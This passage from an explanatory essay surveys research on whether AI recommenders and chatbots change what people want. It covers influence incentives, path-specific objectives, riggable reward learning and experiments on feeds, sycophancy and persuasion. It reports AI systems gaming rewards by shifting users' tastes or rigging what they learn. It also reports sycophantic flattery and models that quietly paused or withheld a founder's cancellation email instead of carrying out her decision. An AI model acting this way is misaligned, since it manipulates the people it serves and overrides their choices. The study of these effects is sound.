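A developer who trains a system on any of the eight objectives has to decide, knowingly or not, which of a person's evaluations count. Several researchers have tried to avoid that decision by making sure that training never rewards the AI for changing the person. If this worked, nobody would need to settle whether natural Bob or influenced Bob is right about conspiracy theories.

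The approach needs a definition of influence. Carroll and colleagues compare how a person's cognitive state develops under the AI's policy $\pi$ with how it would develop under the do-nothing policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$. If $\xi^\theta$ is the sequence of cognitive states the person goes through, the policy influences the person when

$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

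An objective creates an incentive to influence a person if every best policy changes the person's development. If at least one best policy leaves their development unchanged, there is no such incentive, although training may still happen to produce another best policy that does influence them.

### Planning only a short way ahead

The planning horizon is the number of steps whose reward counts in training. Shortening it seems like an obvious way to remove the incentive to influence people, because changing users' future tastes brings the system no reward if their future clicks don't count. Krueger and colleagues argued for short horizons, while YouTube explored longer ones, partly to reduce clickbait. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by showing that the horizon affects influence in several ways at once.

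A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes ten steps to teach someone a difficult idea, or to wear down their resistance to a bad one, a system trained on five-step episodes can't do either within an episode, so training can't reward it for doing so.

A longer horizon also gives influence more time to pay for itself, as with Bob, whom it pays to influence only if there are at least three steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible cognitive states, $\theta_A$, in which they start, and $\theta_B$. Nothing happens by chance. The person moves to $\theta_B$ only if the system takes a particular influencing action in a state that it can reach, and they never move back. Let $\bar r$ be the average real-time reward per step over an endless future, $s_0$ the starting state, $s'$ the state just after the influence, and $\Pi_A$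 the set of policies that never influence the person. Suppose that for some policy $\pi$ and some $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\bar r(\pi, s', \theta_B) \;-\; \max_{\pi_A \in \Pi_A} \bar r(\pi_A, s_0, \theta_A) \;>\; \varepsilon$$

Theorem 1 of their paper states that real-time reward creates an influence incentive for any sufficiently long horizon if the system can earn more per step from the changed person than it ever could from the original one. With enough steps, the system always does best by changing the person.

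The proof works because the system loses a fixed amount of reward to reach the influencing action, while the extra reward it gains afterwards keeps growing. If a system lost 200 points by changing someone and then gained an extra 0.1 points per step, it would recover the loss after 2,000 steps, or 20 days for a feed that makes 100 recommendations a day. The condition is easy to meet, because it requires only that some other version of the person be slightly easier to please. But the theorem assumes that a point counts the same whenever it arrives. A system that heavily discounts later rewards might never recover the 200 points.

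But a longer horizon can also make a system take the later harm from its influence into account, which is why it helps against clickbait. In Carroll and colleagues' example, clickbait earns more than ordinary news at first but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations. Suppose a trusting user gives news 5 points and clickbait 8, and whatever follows clickbait earns only 1. A system with a one-step horizon chooses clickbait. With a two-step horizon, clickbait followed by anything earns 9 points, while news followed by clickbait earns 13, so the system shows news first and saves clickbait for the last step, when no later points can be lost. If it makes a new two-step plan before each item, it always shows news, because each item is the first step of a new plan.

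The shortest possible horizon can produce harmful influence that a longer one prevents. But lengthening the horizon might let the system learn to make people addicted, which takes time but may earn a high reward. In one of the paper's constructed cases, leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing them loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points in the third and one point less in each step after that. Influence earns more in total only if the horizon is between 6 and 15 steps, so a developer who cut the horizon from 20 steps to 10 as a precaution would create the incentive to influence the person.

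It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016, YouTube's recommender picked videos to maximize watch time over the session. This looks like planning only one step ahead, but the length of a session also depends on what the system recommends afterwards. Each time developers retrain the watch-time predictor on sessions from the latest version of the recommender, its predictions come to reflect that version's behavior, and the next version improves on it. Carroll and colleagues show that with accurate enough predictions, repeated retraining eventually produces the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning. Real predictions are noisy and audiences keep changing, so it is unclear how close any platform comes to that result.

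### Where the incentive comes from

A developer can try to remove only the reward a system gets by changing people's preferences, instead of limiting how far ahead the system looks. This requires a map of how the system's actions lead to reward, such as a causal influence diagram. The diagram has a node for each action, each reward and each relevant part of the world, and an arrow from one node to another if the first directly affects the second.

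If arrows lead from the action to some variable $X$, and on from $X$ to the reward, the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$, meaning that the system may be able to get more reward by controlling $X$, depending on the probabilities and reward values. In a diagram of a recommender, one path runs directly from the article to a click. Another runs from the article to the reader's opinions, and from there to later clicks. The second path may give the system an incentive to change the reader's opinions.

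*Agent Incentives* (2021) proposes a way to remove a recommender's incentive to change its user's opinions. Developers first build a model of the user's original opinions, then reward the recommender for the clicks the model predicts instead of the clicks the user makes. Changing the user's opinions then no longer affects the reward. The recommender still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it delivers articles that suit the original opinions.

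An AI with no incentive to control a person's preferences can still influence them. Under initial reward, Derek's assistant has no control incentive on his tastes, since his later misery doesn't affect its score, but it still makes him hate being a poet. By Carroll and colleagues' definition, the assistant still has an influence incentive, because every best policy changes how his preferences develop. They chose this broader definition to include such side effects.

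The diagram can also omit an indirect way for the system to influence people. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) warns that having no incentive to influence one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as its proxy. If angry readers tend to hold more extreme opinions, a system rewarded for making readers angry will also make their opinions more extreme, even if opinions don't affect its reward. *Discovering Agents* (2022) finds that when a recommender optimizes for a model of the user, its policy can still depend, through that model, on how people's opinions change. This could happen, for example, if the developers fitted the model to logs from people whose opinions earlier recommendations had already changed.

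### Delicate states and path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns the idea of cutting a path into a general method. It divides the world into a robust part, for which developers can write a sensible reward, and a delicate part, which is both subtle (hard to write a reward for) and manipulable (easily harmed by deliberate action). A user's political views are an example of the delicate part. There may be no ethical ranking of them, and even if there were, people might not trust a company's engineers to write it down. A share price can be delicate for a different reason, since the law may forbid deliberately moving it.

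The method gives the system credit for what its actions achieve, except for whatever they achieve by way of the delicate state. Let $a$ be the action under evaluation, $\bar a$ a default action, $\pi$ the policy for later steps and $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ the course that the delicate state would take after the default action. The path-specific objective is, up to a constant,

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,a,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}}$$

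This is the total reward if the system takes action $a$ but the person's preferences develop as though it had taken $\bar a$.

The example of the video viewer shows the difference. The viewer initially clicks on 30% of gardening videos and 10% of videos about celebrity feuds, but clicks on 50% of feud videos after seeing 20 of them. Suppose the default action leaves the viewer's tastes unchanged.

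| Over 100 recommendations | Actual clicks | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Only gardening videos | 30 | 30 |
| Only feud videos | 42 | 10 |

The path-specific score treats all 100 feud videos as if the viewer still clicked on only 10% of them, so the system shows gardening videos. If a friend got the viewer interested in feuds and the click rate rose to 50%, the system would start from the new taste and switch to feud videos.

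Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the same behavior with a robot trying to reach ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and collects 10 points, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way round for 1 point. But if the person falls in by accident, even through the second agent's own random error, that agent takes the short path. Similarly, a recommender with such an objective won't try to create a taste but will exploit one it created by mistake, and each mistake becomes part of the starting point for the next decision.

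No experiment can measure these scores for decisions that play out over several steps. Once a viewer has watched 20 feud videos, nobody can observe what that viewer would click if the videos hadn't affected their tastes. Developers therefore need a simulation, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the preferences in it. The most principled is to simulate how preferences would develop under a policy that the developers trust. If developers can't simulate the whole system, they can use a rule of thumb for how preferences normally develop. The crudest option is to hold preferences at their present value, which works if preferences change little.

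A further difficulty is that the path-specific objective removes the system's loss from changing people for the worse as well as its gain. In the clickbait example, if the user's trust counts as delicate, the objective scores each item as though that trust were intact. Clickbait then earns 8 points against 5 at every step, so the system shows nothing else. Carroll and colleagues report the same result for natural shifts reward, the objective they match to this method. A developer could count only tastes, and not trust, as delicate. But that requires distinguishing the two, and Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what is delicate a complicated ethical decision.

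### The method on a toy news site

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on Krueger and colleagues' toy news site, where users come to like whatever the site puts at the top of the page. They treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust, assuming that a site may fairly win loyalty with good service but shouldn't try to change what people care about. They did 100 runs of 2,000 steps each. They changed only the scores that population-based training compared every 10 steps, so that a network gained nothing by shifting users' interests.

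All three ways of filling in the missing preferences reduced the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, though using a random policy as the trusted baseline worked slightly better than the other two. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty developed as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, which moves networks between copies of the environment, did worse here. It slowed the drift at first because it slowed learning, but it eventually made the networks more accurate, which caused more drift.

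Users' interests kept drifting even with the incentive gone, and they drifted somewhat even under a recommender that chose at random. On this site, a recommender that predicts well shows people the same topic often, which makes them like that topic more. A better recommender therefore changes its users more, even if no part of its training rewards the change.

### Learning a reward without steering the answer

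A related problem arises when an AI system learns what a person wants while acting on it, because the system may be able to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. The child earns 10 points for becoming a banker if that is the right career, but only 1 point for becoming a doctor if medicine is the right career.

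Suppose the child knows that their mother will say "banker" and their father "doctor". The child can then choose the career by choosing whom to ask, and Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. If both parents are certain to agree, but the child doesn't know on what, asking either one just reveals a fact. This process is uninfluenceable, because the right reward function depends only on the world, and the child's actions matter only as a way to find out about it. Formally, there must be a rule $\eta$ that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each possible world $\mu$, such that after any history $h$

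$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

A process can be unriggable, meaning that no action changes the expected reward function, and still be influenceable, meaning that an action can change which reward function the agent ends up with. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a chess game, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded for a white victory when it plays black and for a black victory when it plays white. The expected reward function stays the same, because the chance of being rewarded for a white victory is still one half, but the agent now earns its reward by losing, which is much easier.

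In a small grid world based on the career example, a riggable agent that knew both parents would say "doctor" avoided them. As long as it hadn't asked, it counted each career as 50% likely to be right, so it collected the banker's money for an expected 4.9 points. Its score was −0.1 under the reward function it would have learned by asking. An assistant that scores higher while its user's wishes stay vague would also have an incentive not to ask about them.

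Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the reward on what would have happened without the agent. In their example, an agent told to maximize whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. If it is instead told to maximize the reward that would have been in the envelope "if we had not turned you on", forging the note achieves nothing. In the grid world, an agent with this kind of reward learned the reward function the mother would have given, and it had no motive to avoid her or to ask the father instead.

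This approach requires people to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process that humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. If Alice's assistant worked from the envelope, it would treat her later corrections only as evidence of what she would have written if she had never had the assistant. That would keep the assistant from rewriting her wishes, but it would also prevent her from changing her mind with its help, which may be why she wanted it.

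The envelope would also contain no answer to some questions. Alice has views on how firmly her assistant should refuse her a burger only because she has an assistant, much as a couple's wish for a second test depends on the first scan. In the career example, the parents have an answer before the child asks, but when people work out what they want by using a system, there may be no answer beforehand.

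Kasirzadeh and Evans doubt that solutions of this kind transfer to recommenders. The solutions require that the person's true preferences affect nothing the system later observes except the reward. But a recommender's record of clicks depends on the user's tastes, and without that record it couldn't learn to recommend anything. They consider a fixed model of the user's preferences more promising, but a user who became interested in politics independently of the feed would keep getting the old recommendations. Updating the model only for such changes requires a way to distinguish them from changes the recommender caused.

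### When side effects are harmless

Removing an AI's incentive to influence people protects them only if the influence that remains does little harm. Farquhar and colleagues call a state stable if it can withstand actions that aren't aimed at changing it. They compare a state that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but withstands fumbling and even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, because most people can think "critically and independently in the presence of influences in many directions".

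Someone who reads five newspapers with different politics may be hard to move by accident, because the papers' unintended influences partly cancel out. An accurate recommender pushes in one direction, since it keeps showing the person what they already like. Farquhar and colleagues consider a user who, given their current views, is most interested in content that would radicalize them. A path-specific recommender would have no incentive to radicalize this user, but could still do so by showing them what interests them.

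The paper acknowledges this limitation, which it says earlier methods share but don't mention. One bad case can prove that a state is unstable, but there is no comparable proof of stability, so whether a state is stable is an empirical question and a matter of degree. The system's success may also reduce stability. If people resist any one influence because they have many others, a system that replaces the others weakens the resistance its safety depends on.

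A mediation theorist would probably add that technologies such as books, schools and search engines also helped develop a person's capacity for independent thought. A capacity can still be stable and robust if outside influences helped form it.

### What the person would otherwise have wanted

The do-nothing policy, the default action and the envelope all stand for what would have happened without the system's influence. The mediation theorist's main objection is to this comparison. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

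1. To find a system's influence on someone, one has to compare them with the person they would have been without it.
2. That person would still use other feeds and search engines, and would have habits that earlier technologies helped to form.
3. Those technologies also shape what people want and what they count as a reason.
4. The person in the baseline is therefore as much a product of technology as the actual one.
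5. So the baseline doesn't show what the person really wants, and an objective that relies on it protects nothing that is truly theirs.

The first premise describes how all these methods work. The second is true of almost anyone who uses an AI system. The ultrasound scan is good evidence that technologies can do what the third premise describes, though it doesn't show how strongly feeds and chatbots do it. The fourth step follows if other technologies shape people about as deeply as ultrasound does.

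The last step draws two conclusions, and only the first follows. There is no special reason to treat the baseline as the person's true self, but it can still be useful because it only has to isolate one system's contribution. A drug trial can likewise measure a drug's effect on patients who also take other medicines, drink coffee and breathe city air. Designers can stop a system from gaining by its own contribution without deciding whether the rest of the person is authentic.

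The objection is stronger against methods that rely more on the baseline. Natural shifts reward not only discounts a gain but also serves the wants the person would have had without the AI, as though these had authority. If someone's other feeds were turning them into a conspiracy theorist, this objective would have the assistant serve the conspiracy theorist's wants and would give it no credit for helping the person avoid becoming one.

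Even isolating one contribution requires deciding what counts as doing nothing. A personal trainer app can send no messages, but a feed has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the do-nothing action because they reason that a site that ranks by votes would show it, though they admit the choice is somewhat arbitrary. Researchers who study whether social media algorithms amplify certain content most often compare them with a feed in reverse chronological order. Others compare them with a different recommender, no platform at all, or the random recommender from the simulations of preference change.

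Different baselines can give opposite answers. Suppose that a user's interest in political outrage is 40 on some scale. It would have been 45 with a chronological feed, because the user follows angry people, and 30 without the platform. The algorithm has therefore lowered the interest by 5 points compared with a chronological feed, while the platform as a whole has raised it by 10 compared with no platform. Which baseline an objective should use depends on what its developer is responsible for, and measuring the user can't determine that.

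The starting point of the comparison also matters. The path-specific objective starts from the person's present preferences at each decision, so it treats everything the system has already changed as part of the person. The envelope starts from before the system was switched on. This keeps past influence from counting as the person's own, but the comparison becomes more speculative the longer the system runs.

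### One feed, a lifelong assistant and a tool everyone uses

How well the drug-trial reply works depends on the system. The easiest case is a new video feed that someone joined last month while already using five others. The company could delay access for a random group of people who sign up, then compare them with the rest after a few weeks. Technologies would have shaped the tastes of both groups for decades, but the difference between the groups would still show the new feed's average effect, so the mediation theorist's objection has little force here.

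But the result could still mislead. Suppose that all six feeds promote outrage, and any five of them would be enough to make a person fond of it. Removing the new feed, or any one of the others, would then change nothing. By this test none of the six influences anyone, although together they have changed everyone who uses them. The baseline correctly measures each feed's separate contribution but misses the harm they do jointly.

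The lifelong assistant is a harder case. A woman of 30 who has consulted the same assistant every day since she was six might, without it, have chosen different subjects at school, made different friends and had a different career. A study of many people could perhaps estimate the average effect of growing up with an assistant, but to serve her, the assistant needs to know what she in particular would have wanted without it. Even if there is a fact about that, nobody has a usable estimate of it. Some of her wants, such as those about the assistant itself, would have no counterpart in a life without it.

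Her developers could still make a shorter comparison by estimating what she would want next month if the assistant answered only factual questions until then. An objective that used this baseline could stop the assistant from gaining from any new influence on her, but it would have to accept her as she is today, including any ways that 24 years of influence have changed her. So she is separable in baseline from the assistant's influence over the next month, but not from its influence over the past 24 years. That may be enough for developers who want to remove an incentive, but not for anyone who wants to know whether the assistant has served her well.

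The last case is a tool that everyone uses. Taking it away from one person doesn't remove its influence on them. Their friends have opinions that the tool helped to form, and their employer expects work at the speed it allows. Measuring all of this influence would require a comparison with a society without the tool, but there is no such society to observe once everyone has it.

Comparing places with and without the tool works only while it is still spreading. Once the tool is widespread, the only available baseline is one person going without it while others use it. An objective that used this baseline would treat all of the tool's effects on that person through other people as things that would have happened anyway.

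## What has been measured in people

The formal work on influence assumes that AI systems can change what people want. Researchers usually test this by comparing people who use a system with people who use something else, so the result depends partly on what the comparison group uses.

The result also depends on what researchers measure. People can click on different videos because the feed offers different ones, even if their tastes haven't changed. They can also change their opinion of a politician without changing their values. Surveys of opinions and feelings are the most common measure. Values are harder to observe. A study that looked for distorted values in 1.5 million chatbot conversations could, for the most part, count only situations in which distortion was possible.

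### Switching a feed's algorithm on and off

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users saw different political content and engaged less, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that switching an algorithm off might not undo the effects of switching it on. They could test both changes on X, which in 2023 let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. They paid 4,965 active US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks.

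Of these users, 1,206 had been on the chronological feed before. Those who moved to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They also became 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. On an index of all the policy and news questions, they moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Their party identification and hostility to the other party did not change.

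Switching the algorithm off had no such effects, although that comparison included three times as many people. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. People new to the algorithm started following more conservative activists, and a chronological feed keeps showing posts from every account its user follows. After the seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had moved to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not.

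For someone who has used the algorithm for years, a chronological feed therefore partly reflects the algorithm's past suggestions, so it is not a baseline free of the algorithm's influence. An experiment that compares chronological and algorithmic feeds may find no difference because the algorithm has already affected both groups.

The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not switch anyone's algorithmic feed on and then off again to see whether the new opinions lasted. People who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the survey missed, such as a stronger desire for control. Following more conservative accounts also changes someone's feed, which may keep renewing opinions that would otherwise fade.

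### Reordering the posts

Researchers can also test rankings that no platform offers by using a browser extension that reorders posts before people see them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this on X for a week in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. A language model flagged political posts that expressed hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and similar attitudes. The extension moved these posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group, and 1,256 people completed the study.

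People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Moods also changed, but only briefly. In surveys placed within the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger 5 points lower out of 100, but a survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

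In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit, from September 2024 to February 2025. Five groups got feeds meant to inform people or reduce hostility, for example by adding posts from credible news organizations. A sixth group kept the platforms' own rankings. On average, the five new rankings lowered an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

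Both teams equate their effects with roughly two and a half to three and a half years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in the United States. The comparison makes very small effects sound large. The polarization result of Stray and colleagues is significant at the 5% level, which is weak evidence when a study has ten main outcomes. But all five rankings moved polarization in the same direction. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so changing a whole platform might have a larger effect.

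These experiments support the claim that what people see affects them later, which is one condition for a recommender to gain by changing its users. They don't show that any platform's recommender has learned to exploit this. One result suggests that X's recommender was missing easier gains, because reordering the feed from outside the platform increased the time people actively spent on X by 0.32 minutes a day. That couldn't have happened if the recommender had already found the feed that kept people on the site longest. X may optimize for something other than time, but the result gives some reason to doubt that existing recommenders are good enough to exploit slight gains from changing people.

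### Different viewing, similar opinions

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of YouTube with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three experiments, people watched a first video and then chose up to four more, each from a set of four recommendations. Some people got balanced sets, with two videos from each side of the issue. Others got slanted sets, in which three of the four videos took the same side as the one they had just watched. In a fourth experiment, the researchers chose the videos and made some sequences increasingly extreme. The four experiments had 8,883 participants in total.

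The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Conservatives who got them chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often, which is about the difference that choosing at random would produce. In the first three experiments, the only clear effects on policy opinions were two small shifts, of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Conservatives chose fewer liberal videos mostly because the recommendations had changed, so anyone who inferred their tastes from the clicks would have wrongly concluded that they were losing interest in liberal videos.

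The average session lasted 23 minutes, so the experiments can't rule out that years of viewing change people's opinions. They also can't rule out effects on a small number of vulnerable people. Liu and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi et al. (2024) used automated accounts that first copied real users' viewing histories. When the accounts switched from partisan to moderate videos, YouTube's sidebar stopped favoring partisan ones after about 30 videos. The researchers conclude that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences. Their method can separate the effect of current recommendations from a viewer's current taste, but it can't show whether earlier recommendations shaped that taste. If YouTube had helped give someone a taste for partisan videos in 2017, the researchers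 would still count that taste as the viewer's own.

People's behavior can also change for a long time without a lasting change in their tastes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a temporary content moderation campaign meant to do social good. The campaign inadvertently made the platform more engaging, because the recommender shifted people's feeds toward different categories of content in response. Engagement figures alone would not show whether people's tastes had changed or only their feeds.

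### Chatbots that take the user's side

A feed influences people by selecting posts that others wrote, while a chatbot can respond to the details of a user's life. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with or flatter users excessively. The 11 language models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

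They then ran two experiments on how such answers affect people. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a sycophantic answer or a more critical one. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those with a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The effects in the imagined disputes were two to three times as large. In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use that chatbot again.

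Both groups got advice from an AI, so the experiments can't show which kind of advice affected people's confidence. Sycophantic answers may have made them more sure of themselves, critical answers may have made them less sure, or both may have happened. A third group with no chatbot would have helped settle this. In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some people who came away convinced they were right may well have been right.

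### Personalized advice

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) used a task with no correct answer. The 240 participants ranked three anonymized pharmaceutical stocks as investments, discussed them with an AI and then ranked them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. For half the participants, it framed its arguments around the person's demographic profile and values, while the recommendation and the evidence stayed the same. In that half, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. Adapting the AI's style to the person's personality had no reliable effect.

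People who got the personalized arguments felt more influenced, but their ratings of the AI's correctness, trustworthiness and likeability were not detectably higher. A company that monitored only those ratings would have missed the effect on users' decisions. It is unclear how far the result extends, since Rahman and colleagues also cite studies in which personalized political messages were no more persuasive than generic ones. Someone choosing among three similar stocks may be easier to influence than someone with a settled political opinion.

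### A letter that changes the decision

An assistant can also carry out a different decision from the one its user made. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) had 360 people play an investor with $10,000 in a startup. With an AI assistant, they first wrote a letter supporting the startup, then decided to withdraw their money and asked for a cancellation letter. Yang scripted all the assistant's replies. For 60 participants, the assistant produced a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the change.

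Of these 60 people, 45 sent the suspension letter, 7 sent a cancellation letter and 8 sent nothing. In another group of 60, whose assistant complied, 53 sent the cancellation letter. People who got the substituted letter did not see the assistant as trying to change their minds any more than people in the other group did.

But most of the 45 people who sent the substituted letter ended up wanting what they had sent. When Yang asked them afterwards, 34 wanted to suspend the investment and 11 still wanted to cancel it. Even in the compliant group, 26 of 60 people ended up preferring suspension, compared with 42 of 60 who got the substituted letter. The substitution had a large effect on what people did and a smaller one, about 27 percentage points, on what they said they wanted. The original decision may not have been firm, since all 360 participants chose to withdraw when the scenario called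 for it. Some people may also have adopted the new preference to fit the letter they had sent, because Yang asked only after they had acted.

Real models sometimes make similar substitutions. In another of Yang's tests, six models helped a simulated founder work through concerns about taking a company public. The founder then decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. The models announced that decision in 9 of 90 runs. In 36 runs they wrote that the plan was paused or delayed, and in the other 45 they withheld the email. In those 81 runs, the models favored the founder's earlier plan over the later decision, much as an assistant that maximized initial reward would hold Alice to her diet. A sycophantic chatbot makes the opposite mistake by deferring too much to what the user thinks now.

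### How long the effects last

To show that an AI system has had a lasting effect on someone, researchers have to measure that person after the influence has stopped. Few of these experiments did.

| Study | Main effects | Exposure | When the researchers measured them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | Political opinions, accounts followed | About 7 weeks | While people were still on the assigned feed |
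| Stray and colleagues | Feelings about the parties | Up to 6 months | While the extension was still changing feeds |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Feelings about the other party | 7 days | The day after |
| Liu and colleagues | Choice of videos | 23 minutes on average | During and right after viewing |
| Cheng and colleagues | Self-judgment, intentions | One answer or one conversation | Right after |
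| Rahman and colleagues | Ranking of stocks | One conversation | Right after |
| Yang | Letter sent, stated intent | One scenario | During and right after |

The long experiments on feeds show that effects can appear with weeks or months of exposure. This matters for platforms that people use for years, but it doesn't show that anyone would keep the new opinions after leaving. The chatbot experiments are evidence about momentary judgments and choices.

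A 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand provides better evidence of lasting change. An AI discussed conspiracy theories with people who believed them and tailored its arguments to each person. Rahman and colleagues report that these conversations reduced the beliefs by about 20% and that the effect lasted two months. The experiment measured a change in belief rather than preference, and the change was the reverse of what the AI did to Bob.

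### Signs of distortion in real conversations

Experiments can show how AI systems affect people under chosen conditions, but not how often those effects occur in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of such effects in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had language models classify the conversations and summarize the patterns.

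The four researchers, two of them from Anthropic, consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Transcripts rarely show a person's values, so the researchers mostly counted conversations where distortion could occur, and separately looked for signs that it had.

| Kind of distortion | What creates the potential | Severe example | Conversations with signs that it happened |
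|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms doubtful beliefs or invents facts | It confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.048% |
| Value judgment | The user leaves moral judgments to the AI | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | None found |
| Action | The user leaves decisions that involve their values to the AI | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 0.018% |

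Potential for reality distortion was the most common of the severe forms, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

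These figures are rough. The classifier's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, from none to severe. A classifier could meet this standard and still often confuse moderate cases with severe ones, which would badly distort a count of rare events.

Some users whose conversations showed signs of actual distortion had adopted conspiracy theories and acted on them, for example by ending relationships. Most of them still believed the theories. Others had sent personal messages that the AI wrote for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

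Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The researchers could not identify the cause. Risky subjects became more common, but the rates also rose within them. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the rise took several months. Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. The people who leave ratings may also have changed, because better models give users fewer ordinary failures to complain about.

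### Training on users' approval

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. Conversations in which a user seemed to have adopted a false belief also got above-average ratings. Conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgments got ratings well below average. The low ratings are partly built into the measure, since regret counts as one of the signs.

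A chatbot trained to earn these ratings could therefore get higher ones by confirming false beliefs, provided that users didn't find out. Whether training has this effect depends on how a developer turns people's preferences into a reward. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. Choosing the answers that the reward model scored highest did not substantially change the share that were disempowering, even though users had seemed to prefer such answers.

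A model could behave well with most users and badly with the most susceptible without this being visible in an average like this. In the Claude data, users approve of some distorting conversations, and signs of vulnerability, such as a personal crisis or isolation, are recognizable from a single transcript. Training would need both conditions to produce such a model. Severe signs of vulnerability appeared in about one conversation in 300, and potential distortion was more common when users were more vulnerable. If validating vulnerable users' beliefs earned better ratings than questioning those beliefs, a model trained on the ratings could learn to validate beliefs only with these users.

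Large experiments could easily miss this. If one person in 300 were severely vulnerable, the 9,386 participants studied by Stray and colleagues would include about 31 such people, spread over six groups. A better test would compare how a model treats more and less vulnerable users before and after training on their ratings.

### Whose values count as authentic

Sharma and colleagues can call a value judgment inauthentic only if the person has values of their own. They describe these as deep guiding principles that each person has to discover for themselves. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The person knows that the forest matters ecologically, but a discussion with an AI pressures them, without their noticing, into putting economic needs first.

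Someone else might have the same discussion and realize they care about local jobs more than they had thought. The AI would have distorted the first person's judgment and clarified the second person's, although the transcripts could be identical.

Measuring potential distortion avoids this problem by counting delegation, which is visible in a transcript. But people also delegate judgments for good reasons. Sharma and colleagues compare the AI to a doctor, whose control over a patient's treatment creates the potential for disempowerment. Whether the patient is actually disempowered depends on whether the doctor acts in the patient's best interest, as the patient sees it.

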